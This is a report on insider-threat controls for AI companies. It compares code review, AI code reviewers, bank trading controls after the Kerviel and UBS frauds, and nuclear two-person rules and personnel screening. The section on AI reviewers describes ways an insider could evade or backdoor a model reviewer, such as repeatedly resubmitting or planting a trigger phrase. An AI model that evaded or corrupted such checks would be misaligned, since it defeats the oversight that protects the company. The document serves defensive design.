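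In a second experiment, reported in *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 participants a code change with two flaws. It wrote sensitive information into an error message and protected passwords with MD5, an algorithm long known to be broken. Some participants got no special instructions, while others were told that the researchers were interested in security. Two more groups got that instruction and a security checklist, but they did no better than those who got the instruction alone, even when the checklist was tailored to the two flaws.

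| Experiment | Planted flaw | Instructions | Found on first review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braz and colleagues (2021) | SQL injection | General review | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| Braz and colleagues (2021) | No check for negative numbers | General review | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Braz and colleagues (2022) | Sensitive data in an error message | General review | 1 of 33 (3%) |
| Braz and colleagues (2022) | Sensitive data in an error message | Focus on security | 19 of 41 (46%) |
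| Braz and colleagues (2022) | Broken password protection | General review | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Braz and colleagues (2022) | Broken password protection | Focus on security | 25 of 41 (61%) |

(The text of the 2021 paper gives 18% for the negative numbers, but its own table works out to 21%.)

A reviewer without instructions had a 3% chance of noticing the leaked data. Two such reviewers working independently would have only about a 6% chance that at least one noticed. Asking a single reviewer to think about security raised that reviewer's chance to 46%, so it makes sense for a company to try this before hiring more reviewers.

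The participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code online, and the researchers gave five dollars to charity for each person who finished. A colleague who knows the code might do better. But the flaws were ordinary mistakes that nobody had tried to hide, and an insider could choose a subtler flaw and describe the change as routine cleanup.

Code review is therefore a weak defense against a skilled saboteur. BAB still helps, because it forces the saboteur to leave a permanent record of the change under their own name, which investigators can find later. Many people who would tamper with a file on a shared machine would hesitate to leave such a record.

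### Why research fits the model badly

Google makes an exception for research. It writes that iterative development of machine learning code is one of the few kinds of work that don't suit human review before deployment, and that it uses "alternative controls that compensate for human review" there. The paper doesn't describe these controls, though they would be the most useful part of it for an AI company.

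The early employee who brought code review to Google saw it as the company's move from a research codebase, built for quick prototyping, to a production codebase that future engineers would have to read. Much research code has no future readers. A researcher may change one line, train a small model for 20 minutes, look at the result and change the line again. Twelve rounds take four hours, but they would take 52 if each round first had to wait four hours for approval. The reviewer would also have spent time on eleven versions that the researcher threw away.

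Settings passed at launch cause a similar problem. Google's default policy requires review before anyone changes them, but research experiments often consist of changing these settings. They determine how fast the model learns, which data it sees and which grader scores it, which also makes them a convenient place to hide tampering.

Many researchers also work in notebooks, which are documents that mix code with its results. They can run the pieces of code in any order, and edit and rerun them, so a reviewer who approves the saved notebook may not have seen what the researcher ran.

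Training data is even harder to review. A reviewer reading 250 words a minute would need 800 hours, or 20 working weeks, to read a batch of 40,000 new examples of 300 words each. Reading a random sample helps if the batch contains enough bad examples. If 250 of the examples are bad, a sample of 400 has about a 92% chance of including at least one, although the reviewer still has to recognize it. If a pretraining set of 250 million documents contained 250 bad ones, a sample of 400 would have about a 1 in 2,500 chance of including any.

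Finally, researchers and engineers often need direct access to the computers that do the training. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the company's model, Claude, some text and access to the cluster. Claude went through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, and found and fixed the cause in about two hours. Anthropic estimates this would normally have taken two to three days. Requiring a second person to approve every change of setting would have slowed the work badly. But anyone with the same access could also alter a job directly, without going through code review.

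One solution is to base the controls on where the work will be used. BAB already does something like this. Its policies are tied to the identity a program runs under, so the same code can be subject to different rules in different places. SLSA likewise lets an organization protect its main branch without restricting experimental branches. An AI company could let researchers experiment freely in jobs that can't write to the next release's data, graders or checkpoints, and require a second person's approval to move anything from an experiment into that release.

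This would remove most of the waiting, but it would not make a dataset or checkpoint easier to read. To check those files, the second person would have to rely on tests and signed records of where the files came from.

### When a model writes the code and a model reviews it

AI has since made line-by-line review difficult in ordinary engineering too. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. The figure for September was over 90%, according to a securities filing reported by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). According to the same filing, the average amount of code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

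If Google's reviewers had to read 45 times as much code at their old pace, their 3.2 hours of review a week would become 144 of the week's 168 hours. This is only an illustration, because Google and Anthropic differ and Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate real productivity. But even a fraction of that increase would be too much for people to read carefully, and Anthropic says human review has already become a bottleneck.

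Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they can merge. In a retrospective analysis, it found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is impressive, because the bugs had gotten past Anthropic's engineers. However, they were honest mistakes, so the figure does not show whether the reviewer would notice deliberate sabotage. It also does not show how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

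Companies can already count an AI reviewer's approval toward the approvals a code change requires. In August 2025, GitHub told users that reviews by its AI assistant, Copilot, did not count. GitHub changed this on 1 September 2026 (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. Once they enable it, Copilot's approval meets the requirement "the same way a teammate's approval would," according to GitHub's documentation. A few days before allowing these approvals, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to code written by bots, including its own coding agent.

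If a researcher has one model write a change and another approve it, only one person has taken part. GitHub addresses half of this problem. It doesn't let someone who asks Copilot to write a change supply the required approval, which is right because that person is in effect the author. But if the company's settings let Copilot's approval count on such a change, the approval could come from another copy of the same software.

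Under SLSA's definition, an AI reviewer can't be the second trusted person because it is not human. SLSA does let an organization exempt a "trusted robot" from a policy, for example so that it can merge changes without two-person review. SLSA's examples are bots that do narrow jobs, such as moving code between repositories. A company could try to apply this exemption to an AI reviewer, but SLSA requires that no single person be able to influence a trusted robot's identity or code. GitHub's reviewer takes its custom instructions from the same branch as the change under review, so an author can alter both together. This is useful for testing new instructions but poorly suited to a control on insiders.

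There is still a good case for counting the AI reviewer's approval. The AI can read every line of every change without getting tired. A company can have it look for security problems every time, whereas the human reviewers in the 2022 experiment mostly missed them unless asked to look. A junior engineer may find it hard to refuse the head of research, and an AI reviewer that another team controls might do better because it has no career to threaten. And if people have stopped reading most changes closely, the realistic alternative to an AI approval may be a human who approves changes without reading them.

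The argument against using an AI model as the reviewer is that an insider may have some control over it. Testing an attack on a human colleague would reveal it, but an insider may be able to test dozens of versions on a private copy of the model and submit the one that passes. Repeated submissions can work even without a private copy. If a reviewer rejects a malicious change 90% of the time and its verdicts vary independently, ten submissions give the insider a 65% chance of at least one approval. In practice, the verdicts would not be fully independent, but a human colleague would become suspicious long before the tenth attempt.

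Two copies of one model may also share blind spots, so the reviewer may miss the mistakes that the writer tends to make. At an AI company, someone with write access to the training pipeline might be able to tamper with the reviewer itself, for instance by planting a backdoor that makes it approve any code containing a certain phrase. Google did not have to consider this danger when it designed BAB.

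A company can reduce these risks by having another team control the reviewer's instructions and model version, log every rejected attempt, and alert a person when an author keeps resubmitting. It can also use an older model whose weights the author never had permission to change. With these precautions, an AI reviewer is a serious check on honest mistakes, probably better than a hurried colleague. But it is much less convincing as protection against the researcher who directs it, and that protection is the reason for requiring a second person. A second person should still approve changes to the data, graders, checkpoints or settings of a model headed for release. AI approval seems good enough for most other code.

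Some developers are building tools that still require human approval. The TODO Group (2026), an association of people who run companies' open-source programs, described OpenFab, a system that signs a record of how an AI produced each change. OpenFab also requires a set number of approvals, so nobody can merge their own work.

The AI reviewer can help the human by pointing out the lines that deserve attention, since people find more problems when they know what to look for. But its verdict may lead the human to miss problems, because someone who has already seen "ready to approve" has less reason to read on. The company could show the AI's comments immediately and withhold its verdict until the human has decided.

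## Trading desks after the Société Générale loss

Banks have monitored their traders for decades. Like researchers who can change a training pipeline, traders make many quick decisions with large consequences, and few colleagues understand those decisions well enough to check them. The best-documented failure of this monitoring was at Société Générale, a French bank. In January 2008, the bank discovered that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had secretly bet about €49 billion on rising share prices, more than the bank's capital. The bank closed the positions over three days and lost €6.4 billion. Kerviel's hidden gains of €1.5 billion from 2007 reduced the overall loss to €4.9 billion.

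### How fake trades hid real ones

Banks separate duties in trading by dividing the work among three groups. The front office consists of the traders and their managers. The middle office records trades, calculates profits and checks risks. The back office settles trades by exchanging confirmations with the other party (the counterparty) and moving the money and securities. Kerviel had worked in the middle office before he became a trader, according to the French finance minister's *Rapport au Premier ministre* (2008), so he knew the checks well.

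His desk sold turbo warrants, which are leveraged bets on a share or an index, and made offsetting trades to protect the bank. It also did arbitrage. Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee* (2008) explains this as buying one portfolio while selling a very similar one at a slightly different price. In both kinds of business, two large positions nearly cancel out, so the bank watched the difference between them:

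net position = purchases − sales

gross position = purchases + sales

Suppose a trader buys €1 billion of index futures, which are contracts that gain value when the index rises, and sells €1 billion of similar ones. The gross position is €2 billion, the net position is zero, and a falling market costs the bank almost nothing. If the trader has invented the sale, the bank's computers still show a net position of zero, but a 10% fall costs the bank €100 million.

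Jérôme Kerviel's desk at Société Générale had to keep its net position within €125 million. His manager checked this satisfactorily, but by January 2008 the real position was almost 400 times the limit.

Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's internal auditors, the General Inspection department, reconstructs the fraud. It lists 947 fictitious trades that hid positions and another 115 fictitious trades, entered in pairs, that hid profits. In one pair, Kerviel recorded buying 2,266,500 shares of a solar company at €63 and selling them at €53, which created a fake loss of €22.7 million. He also used at least nine false accounting adjustments.

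A fake trade has no real counterparty, so a bank can expose it by asking the named counterparty to confirm it. Kerviel therefore chose types of trades that nobody would check for a while. Some had a start date weeks away, and banks confirmed those only a few days before that date. Others were with a subsidiary of Société Générale, and the bank checked those against its own books only once a month. Many listed the counterparty as "pending" or left the field blank. He deleted each trade before the bank was due to check it and entered a new one. The inspectors found that only 2 of the 947 trades named an outside bank.

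Kerviel could do this because traders on his desk had wide rights to create, change and delete trades in the bank's system. The French banking regulator, the Commission bancaire (2008), found that the bank had a project to remove those rights but had not yet extended it to his desk.

### Seventy-four alerts

The inspectors counted 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades between June 2006 and January 2008. They linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other 10. Staff usually responded by clearing the anomaly:

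| Check that raised the alert | Alerts | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Market risk limits | 25 | Blamed recurring problems with recording trades, told Kerviel and his managers, and made sure the figure returned to normal |
| Trading results against the accounts | 13 | Accepted Kerviel's explanations and corrections, even improbable ones |
| Front-office against back-office records | 10 | Followed the procedure without verifying what he told them |
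| Review of account balances | 7 | Confirmed that the balances matched management data |
| Entry of trades | 6 | Followed the procedure without verifying what he told them |
| Accounts between group companies | 5 | Accepted that someone had entered the wrong counterparty |
| Other checks | 8 | Mostly accepted a correction or explanation; one alert exposed the fraud |

The inspectors found only three cases in which control staff had broken a procedure. Staff were required to resolve discrepancies, and deleting a fake trade was enough to resolve one. Nobody had told them to ask why the same trader kept causing discrepancies, and the Commission bancaire noted that the bank had no way of spotting a large number of anomalies from one person. The departments were also organized by product, so each saw only part of the pattern.

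Staff also relied on Kerviel to explain his own trading. In November 2007, the futures exchange Eurex asked the bank about his strategy and mentioned a purchase of 6,000 contracts, worth nearly €1.2 billion, in two hours. The bank's compliance department passed on Kerviel's explanations, and his manager did not react. Tian Keyu's colleagues at ByteDance said that he likewise sat in the meetings where they tried to work out what was crashing their jobs.

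Supervision had been weakest when the fraud began to grow rapidly. Kerviel's manager left in January 2007, and the desk had no replacement until April. Kerviel approved the March results of his main account himself. By the end of that month, he had built up a hidden position of €5.5 billion. The new manager had no trading experience and did not look at the traders' individual trades, although the inspectors concluded that doing so would have exposed the fraud.

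The middle-office assistant assigned to Kerviel was supposed to provide a first check, but he entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades himself. On 31 December 2007 he emailed Kerviel with a subject line giving a figure very close to the hidden profit. The inspectors suspected collusion but left the question to the courts, which held Kerviel alone criminally liable. Even an honest assistant would have found it hard to object. The Commission bancaire found that such assistants formally reported to the middle office but in practice lacked the necessary independence from traders.

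Société Générale also had too few people to investigate. Trading volumes had doubled in a year, and the middle office was short of staff. PwC, a consultancy, found a "mismatch" between the control staff's resources and the level of trading activity, according to Risk.net's *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*. Companies whose research teams grow quickly should expect the same problem.

In its *Kerviel case* (2016), Société Générale blamed Kerviel's lies and forgeries for the failure of its controls. This explanation is true but incomplete, because fraud controls have to work against people who lie.

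The inspectors did not publish a count of the alerts that other traders had caused, so it is hard to tell from Kerviel's 74 how much he stood out at the time. They searched the bank's trading business worldwide for anyone else who had used his methods, looking for similar trades and for warning signs such as taking little leave or unusual growth in profits. Most searches for rare offenders flag mainly innocent people, and this one singled out 315 employees for closer examination, none of whom had committed a similar fraud.

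### How the bank caught him

In early January 2008, as the bank was closing its annual accounts, Kerviel changed the counterparty on eight fictitious trades from the subsidiary to a small outside broker. The finance minister's report suggests that he wanted to avoid questions about accounts between group companies. On 7 January, the daily risk report showed a very large exposure to the broker. Staff asked Kerviel about it, and one later admitted to not having understood his answer. After he deleted the trades on 9 January, the alert disappeared and the risk department considered the matter closed.

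On 8 January the back office had sent a copy of its records to the accountants who calculate how much capital the bank must hold, and Kerviel's deletion did not affect this copy. A week later, the accountants' calculation showed the exposure again, and this time they kept asking about it. Kerviel named a different counterparty and supplied forged emails. On 19 January, the bank contacted that counterparty and learned that the trades did not exist.

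The bank caught Kerviel about 16 days after he named an outside firm as the counterparty to his fake trades. He had gone undetected for two and a half years while he listed a subsidiary of the bank or a placeholder instead.

French courts convicted Kerviel of forgery, breach of trust and fraudulent data entry, and his five-year sentence became final in 2014. He maintained that his managers must have known about the hidden positions. The inspectors found that they had not, but that one had tolerated smaller unauthorized bets. The Commission bancaire fined the bank €4 million, close to the €5 million legal maximum at the time but less than a thousandth of the loss. Because the bank was also at fault, France's highest court overturned the order that Kerviel repay €4.9 billion, and in September 2016 an appeals court reduced the sum to €1 million.

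### What each control catches

Confirmation and reconciliation are the most direct defense against fake trades. In confirmation, the counterparty independently states the terms of the trade. In reconciliation, staff compare two sets of records, such as the trader's list and the clearing broker's statement. The finance minister's report recommended always doing this for counterparties inside the group as well as outside it.

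The bank also had a useful record of Kerviel's real positions in its broker's daily statement of the deposits required for each futures account. From April 2007, Kerviel's main account made up about a quarter of the deposits that his division owed the broker's Frankfurt office, and as much as 60% in early November. The staff who received the statement only had to cover the total. They didn't know that only Kerviel's trading center used the account, so nobody compared its deposits with the trading he was supposed to be doing.

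Limits catch traders who take on too much risk if they measure the right thing and the bank enforces them. The Commission bancaire found that Kerviel's desk had no limits on gross positions or on positions within the day. Staff had also seen many breaches of the limits that did exist, and treated those limits more as warnings than as binding rules. A gross limit would have been much harder to evade with fake trades, because a fake sale increases the gross position.

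Limits can also apply before a trade happens. In the US, Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to a market to check orders automatically before sending them. The check must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or that appear to be mistakes, and the broker must keep control of it. A daily cap on each trader's purchases would have stopped Kerviel's real ones whatever he typed into the bank's records, because invented sales never go to an exchange.

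These limits are at least as useful against honest mistakes as against deliberate misconduct. In August 2012, the US brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes after a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The SEC fined it $12 million in its first case under the rule, and noted that no second technician had reviewed the installation.

Mandatory leave catches schemes that need regular upkeep. The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation advised banks in 1995 to keep employees away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks a year. The Federal Reserve issued similar guidance in 1996 for people in sensitive positions, including traders. It also advised cutting off their remote access while they are away and having someone else do their work.

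Kerviel told investigators that he took only four days off in 2007, according to ENN's *Kerviel says SocGen must have known of his trades*. He added that a trader who takes no holiday "does not want to leave his book to someone else," and that his managers should have noticed. The head of the wider desk had noticed and formally raised it with him four times, but accepted his explanations, which repeatedly referred to his father's death. Société Générale had a leave rule, but his managers did not enforce it.

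Two weeks of leave might not have exposed Jérôme Kerviel's fake trades if a colleague had only answered his phone while he was away. Some of the trades had start dates about a month away, so they could have gone unconfirmed until after he returned. To expose them, the colleague would have had to take over his positions and account for them.

Leave would help an AI company in fewer cases. ByteDance's training jobs might have become noticeably more stable if Tian had been away for two weeks, assuming his colleagues are right that he kept adjusting his methods. A poisoned dataset needs no upkeep, so its author's absence would not reveal it.

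Recording calls and messages mostly helps investigators after misconduct has happened. EU rules require firms to record calls and electronic messages that relate to certain trades and keep them for at least five years. US brokers must keep business communications for at least three years. In surveillance, software or compliance staff also search the messages for signs of misconduct.

Kerviel used seven forged emails to back up his explanations at Société Générale, and gave the first to control staff in May 2007. Inspectors later searched the email archive and found no messages from the supposed senders on those dates. The same search in May might have ended the fraud eight months earlier. This is an argument for checking the archive when a particular claim looks doubtful, which intrudes far less on staff than reading all their email.

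Rules on personal trading deal with conflicts of interest. In the US, brokers' employees need their employer's written consent to hold an investment account at another firm, and investment advisers must require staff with access to sensitive information to report their holdings and trades. These rules help catch people who buy shares just before their firm does, but they would have done little about Kerviel, since the inspectors found no sign that he had diverted money to himself. He stood to gain through his bonus, which was €60,000 for 2006. For 2007 he asked for €600,000 and was offered €300,000.

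### The same hole at UBS

The lessons from Société Générale were public by the middle of 2008. In September 2011, the Swiss bank UBS announced that it had lost about $2.3 billion through unauthorized trades that Kweku Adoboli made in London. Burroughes (2012) noted in *FSA Fines UBS, Swiss Regulator Keeps Bank Under Watch* that Adoboli worked on a "Delta One" desk. Kerviel's desk had been part of a group with the same name.

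Adoboli also covered real index futures with fictitious trades that settled far in the future. UBS told investors in October 2011 that two controls had not been working: confirming with the counterparty equity trades that settled more than 15 days later, and reconciling trades between the bank's own desks. Kerviel had exploited the same two weaknesses.

The FSA, then the UK's financial regulator, fined UBS £29.7 million for failures between June and September 2011 (*Final Notice*, 2012). It found that UBS's system accepted trades with internal counterparties without enough detail, and that support staff saw their role more as helping traders than challenging them. According to Finextra's *UBS fined £29.7 million by FSA over rogue trading incident*, managers also let traders override risk limits and did not question large profits that end-of-day positions could not explain.

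The FSA had also fined UBS £8 million (*Final Notice*, 2009) for control failures in 2006 and 2007, in a case that involved unauthorized trades with clients' money. Even after that fine and the French case, UBS did not ensure that staff were confirming trades in the summer of 2011. An accountant kept asking about trades that didn't add up until Adoboli confessed in an email.

A jury convicted him of two counts of fraud by abuse of position but acquitted him of the false accounting charges, which concerned the fictitious trades (Clifford Chance, *FSA update 26 November 2012*, 2012). He received a seven-year sentence. Any company that adopts a control should test it, for example by entering a harmless fake trade, or making a harmless unapproved change to a dataset, and seeing whether anyone asks about it.

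### Messages outside the record

Another weakness of communications surveillance is that people can use channels that it doesn't cover. In September 2022, the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 Wall Street firms whose employees had routinely discussed business in text messages and on apps such as WhatsApp, which the firms did not archive. The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, announced another $710 million in penalties the same day. Further cases followed, including one in January 2025 in which 12 firms agreed to pay more than $63 million.

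The violation was failing to keep the messages, so the regulators did not have to prove that any of them concealed fraud. Many were probably sent for convenience. But the senders included senior executives and the supervisors who were supposed to enforce the policy. A saboteur who knows which channels the company records will avoid them, so reading researchers' chat messages is unlikely to reveal much.

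### Why traders put up with it, and what it costs

Traders accept more monitoring than most office workers would, though their use of private apps shows that this acceptance has limits. Several things probably make them more willing to accept it. Many need a license or registration to work, which a regulator can take away. The law requires much of the monitoring, so being recorded does not mean the employer suspects anyone in particular. Written policies tell staff which calls and accounts are covered. The pay is good, and a trader who objects will find similar rules at other banks.

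Few of these conditions hold for AI researchers. They are well paid, but they need no license, and a researcher who dislikes one company's monitoring may be able to move to a competitor that monitors less. An AI company can at least copy the written scope, within the limits of privacy law.

Banks also use pay to enforce the controls. After the fraud, Société Générale began to defer bonuses and gave itself the power to take them back. UBS withheld or recovered more than £34 million from employees involved in its own failures. The risk of losing pay gives managers a personal reason to follow up alerts.

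Société Générale said in 2016 that it had spent more than €200 million since 2008 on making its market activities safer and more efficient. That is about 4% of what Kerviel lost, so the spending would pay for itself if it had about a 1-in-25 chance of preventing another such loss. However, the bank's figure covers more than fraud controls and leaves out the time traders lose to those controls. Some of the most useful measures, such as monitoring deleted trades, gross amounts and traders' leave, were cheap because the bank already had most of the data it needed.

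### When the trades are real

The case closest to the problem at AI companies involved a researcher at Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that relies on computer models to decide what to trade. In September 2025, US prosecutors charged the researcher, Wu, whom the firm had fired in 2024, with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, alleging that he had secretly changed the models' parameters. According to Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025), when the firm uncovered the scheme, Wu allegedly made further unauthorized changes to hide the earlier ones. Each charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

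The SEC (2025) found that Two Sigma employees had identified vulnerabilities in the firm's models by March 2019, but that the firm did not address them until August 2023. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, after voluntarily repaying $165 million to affected funds and accounts. The settlement also covered a violation of the SEC's whistleblower protection rule, which matters because colleagues may be the first to notice tampering.

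Most of the controls that Kerviel evaded would not have caught this. The altered models led to real trades with real counterparties, who would have confirmed them all. The records would have matched, and the positions could have stayed within every limit. A changed parameter would also have kept working while the researcher was on leave.

Banks can catch invented trades because someone outside the trader's control, such as the counterparty or the clearing broker, holds a separate record of trades. Confirmation and reconciliation depend directly on this record, as does any check on risk or profit that starts from the list of trades. No outside party holds a comparable record of what a grader, a checkpoint or a model's parameters should contain. An AI company would have to create one, for instance by having another team keep a fingerprint of each approved file where researchers can't change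 it. Checking a file against its stored fingerprint would reveal changes made after approval, but not problems already present when the company approved the file.

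## Nuclear sites: the two-person rule and reliability screening

The US armed forces require a second person to be present during work with nuclear weapons. They don't rely on checking the work afterward, as a bank can with a trade, because the worst outcome is more serious than a loss of money. The armed forces and the civil nuclear industry also screen people before giving them access, and keep screening them for as long as they have it.

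### Nobody alone with a weapon

The US military's two-person rule bars anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon or with certain critical parts of one. At least two authorized people must be present the whole time, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong or unauthorized. NIST's strict definition of dual authorization uses nearly the same words. A loyal guard who doesn't know how a technician should handle a warhead can't serve as the technician's second person, and neither can a qualified colleague in the next room. The Air Force calls the places where the rule applies "no-lone zones".

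Land-based missiles also have a version of the rule. Two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. But the rule binds only the people who carry out a launch order. The president can give the order alone, much as a chief executive may be able to overrule a control that applies to everyone else.

The strength of the rule depends partly on who chooses the pairs. Suppose that one authorized person in 1,000 would help to sabotage a weapon (an invented figure). If a schedule assigns partners at random, a saboteur has a 0.1% chance of getting a willing one. If the saboteur can pick from 50 colleagues, the chance that at least one of them is willing is

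1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

That is almost 50 times higher. The saboteur would still have to find the willing colleague, and asking around is risky where everyone has a duty to report suspicious behavior. But in software, the author of a change often chooses who reviews it, and a company that wants protection from insiders should not allow this for its most sensitive changes.

### Power plants and stores of nuclear material

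The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civil nuclear sites in the US. Its main security rule for reactors, 10 CFR 73.55, requires each power plant to run an insider mitigation program that combines screening, drug testing, cybersecurity and physical protection. The NRC requires two-person control only at particular points in a plant. Each plant has two alarm stations, for example, and the operator in one can't switch off a detector or disable a lock on a sensitive door without the agreement of the operator in the other. At fuel facilities with bomb-grade material, a related rule requires at least two people, working as a team, to witness the packing of a shipment and certify what is in it.

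Another rule, 10 CFR 73.56, covers who may walk around a plant without an escort. The plant checks the person's identity, past jobs, credit and criminal record, and arranges a psychological assessment. Supervisors and coworkers must then watch for troubling behavior and report it, a practice the industry calls behavioral observation. At least every 31 days, a manager must also re-approve the list of people allowed into each vital area, which contains the equipment that keeps the reactor safe. Access under this form of least privilege expires unless a manager renews it, whereas the login used by the engineer who deleted 89 terabytes in Beijing had no expiry date.

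The International Atomic Energy Agency gives similar advice to governments in its guide on insider threats, NSS 8-G, which it revised in 2020. The guide separates preventive measures, which keep likely offenders out or limit their opportunities, from protective measures, which detect, delay and respond to a malicious act. The measures include the two-person rule. The guide is not binding, so how strictly a site applies the rule depends on national law.

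Part 26 of the NRC's fitness-for-duty regulations requires drug and alcohol tests and limits working hours, since an exhausted operator can be as dangerous as a drunk one. The test results are among the few hard numbers on personnel screening. In 2025, 1,174 workers failed the tests, the highest total in five years, and plants caught a record 293 trying to cheat, according to *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations* (Moltzen, 2026). These counts do not show what share of the workforce has a problem.

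Moltzen also describes one of the cases, in which a licensed reactor operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee gave a sample for a random test on 17 July 2025 and was on duty two days later. The laboratory reported on 28 July that he had tested positive for cocaine, and he tested positive again two months later when he tried to regain access. No supervisor had seen a reason to test him, so random testing caught someone whom behavioral observation had missed, but the result took 11 days.

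The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule it proposed in June, would reduce the yearly rate of random tests for most plant employees. Plants must currently carry out enough random tests each year to equal 50% of the workforce. The proposal would lower this to 25% for employees outside critical safety and security roles, but keep it at 50% for reactor operators, guards and contractors. The change would eliminate about 12,600 tests a year, which implies that it affects roughly 50,000 employees.

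The agency's reason is that tests of this group have produced few positive results in 35 years. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the tests may be keeping the number down. New York State objected that the agency had offered no substantive analysis, and asked for one before any cut. The agency could get some evidence fairly easily by lowering the testing rate at a few plants first and comparing them with the rest.

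The proposal covers much more than drug tests, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates that the whole package would save it and the industry about $45 million to $52 million a year. Its press release, *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*, defends the package as a move from prescriptive rules to performance-based ones that address credible risks. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the package would let plant owners dramatically weaken their defenses to save money. The security rule still appeared to be pending in late October, because *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalized under the same presidential order.

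### The Human Reliability Program

The Department of Energy, which is responsible for building and maintaining US warheads, screens staff in its most sensitive jobs more thoroughly than nuclear power plants screen theirs. The department's *Human Reliability Program* (2004) merged two older schemes into one. eCFR's *Human Reliability Program* (2004), from the US government's online code of regulations, gives the current text, which the department rewrote in 2018.

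The program covers people who have access to the largest category of bomb-usable material, work on nuclear explosives, or know the weak points in the protection of shipments. Managers can nominate other jobs in which a person could do comparable damage. They must first consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make the screening unnecessary, and adopt those controls if feasible. An AI company could usefully do the same when a researcher's job looks too dangerous for an unscreened person, by first asking whether the job needs all its permissions.

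A new employee needs a Q clearance, which is the department's version of Top Secret. The employee signs releases that let the department collect and share personal information, takes a course on the program, and undergoes drug and alcohol tests, a medical examination, a psychological test and an interview with a psychologist. Anyone who has used a hallucinogen in the past five years is ineligible. Some positions also require a counterintelligence evaluation, which can include a polygraph.

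Four reviews then take place every year:

| Reviewer | Yearly task |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | Judges from personal knowledge whether the employee can do the work safely and reliably |
| Doctor and psychologist | Examine and interview the employee, and repeat the psychological test every third year |
| Management official | Weighs the supervisor's review, the medical findings and the test results |
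| Security specialist | Reads the employee's security file |

A certifying official decides whether the employee may continue for another 12 months at most. Any doubt counts against the employee.

Between reviews, the employee takes random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year and has two hours to show up. An employee with a breath alcohol reading of 0.02% or more must go home and stay off sensitive duties for 24 hours. To protect employees from a manager with a grudge, a test based on suspicion requires the agreement of at least two supervisors or managers, one of whom must be in the employee's line of command or on the program's medical staff.

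Employees must also tell the program's medical staff at once about any physical or mental condition that requires medication or treatment, and see them in person after five consecutive days of sick leave. They must report any colleague whose behavior suggests a problem. The rule lists 13 kinds of concern for supervisors to look for. Some are clearly serious, such as threats to destroy property, but others, such as moodiness or appearing to be under unusual stress, could at times apply to a large share of employees, nearly all of whom will never sabotage anything.

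If a supervisor reasonably believes that an employee has become unreliable, the supervisor must immediately remove the employee from sensitive duties, cut off their access to the material, including escorted access, and notify the management official within 24 hours. The employee gets written notice within five business days. Under the rule, the removal is a precaution and is not in itself a reason to stop the employee's pay.

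The management official then investigates and either reinstates the employee or writes up the case for the certifying official. Only the senior federal manager at the site can revoke the certification. A department lawyer first checks the report behind the decision, and the employee receives the reasons in writing. The employee can ask for reconsideration or a hearing, and an under secretary of the department can overturn the revocation.

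The duty to report treatment may lead an employee who feels depressed to put off seeing a doctor, because the visit could result in removal from the job. The workforce would then be less healthy, and the program's managers would know less about its health. Keeping people on full pay during a temporary removal reduces the incentive to delay, and is probably the most important part of the process for another employer to copy.

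### The drained turbine at Doel 4

On 5 August 2014, somebody sabotaged Doel 4, a large reactor in northern Belgium that then belonged to the utility Electrabel. They opened a valve and drained the oil that lubricated the turbine, which the reactor's steam turns to make electricity. About 65,000 liters ran out in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. The plant shut down automatically, but too late to save the turbine.

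The damage was in the non-nuclear part of the plant. Ten years later, BRF, Belgium's German-language public broadcaster, reported that the saboteur had opened the valve by hand and turned its sign so that it still showed "closed." A colleague walking past would have seen nothing wrong. The saboteur could change the sign, just as Kerviel could change his trade records at Société Générale.

Electrabel said no outsiders had entered the plant, according to Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014). World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014) reported that regulators suspected a worker within days. Investigators considered both terrorism and sabotage by an employee with a grudge against management.

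The reactor was out of service for about four and a half months. Electrabel planned to restart it on 21 December, after finishing the repairs sooner than expected. Estimates of the cost vary a lot:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| VRT NWS, during the repairs | €30 million for repairs |
| Power Engineering, August 2014 | Up to €40 million in lost income for each month offline |
| The Brussels Times, more than five years later | Over €100 million for repairs |
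| BRF, August 2024 | Just under €140 million for repairs and lost output |

The early forecast of lost income would come to about €180 million for the whole outage, more than BRF's total for everything. The forecast was probably too high, though the later figure may leave out some of the losses.

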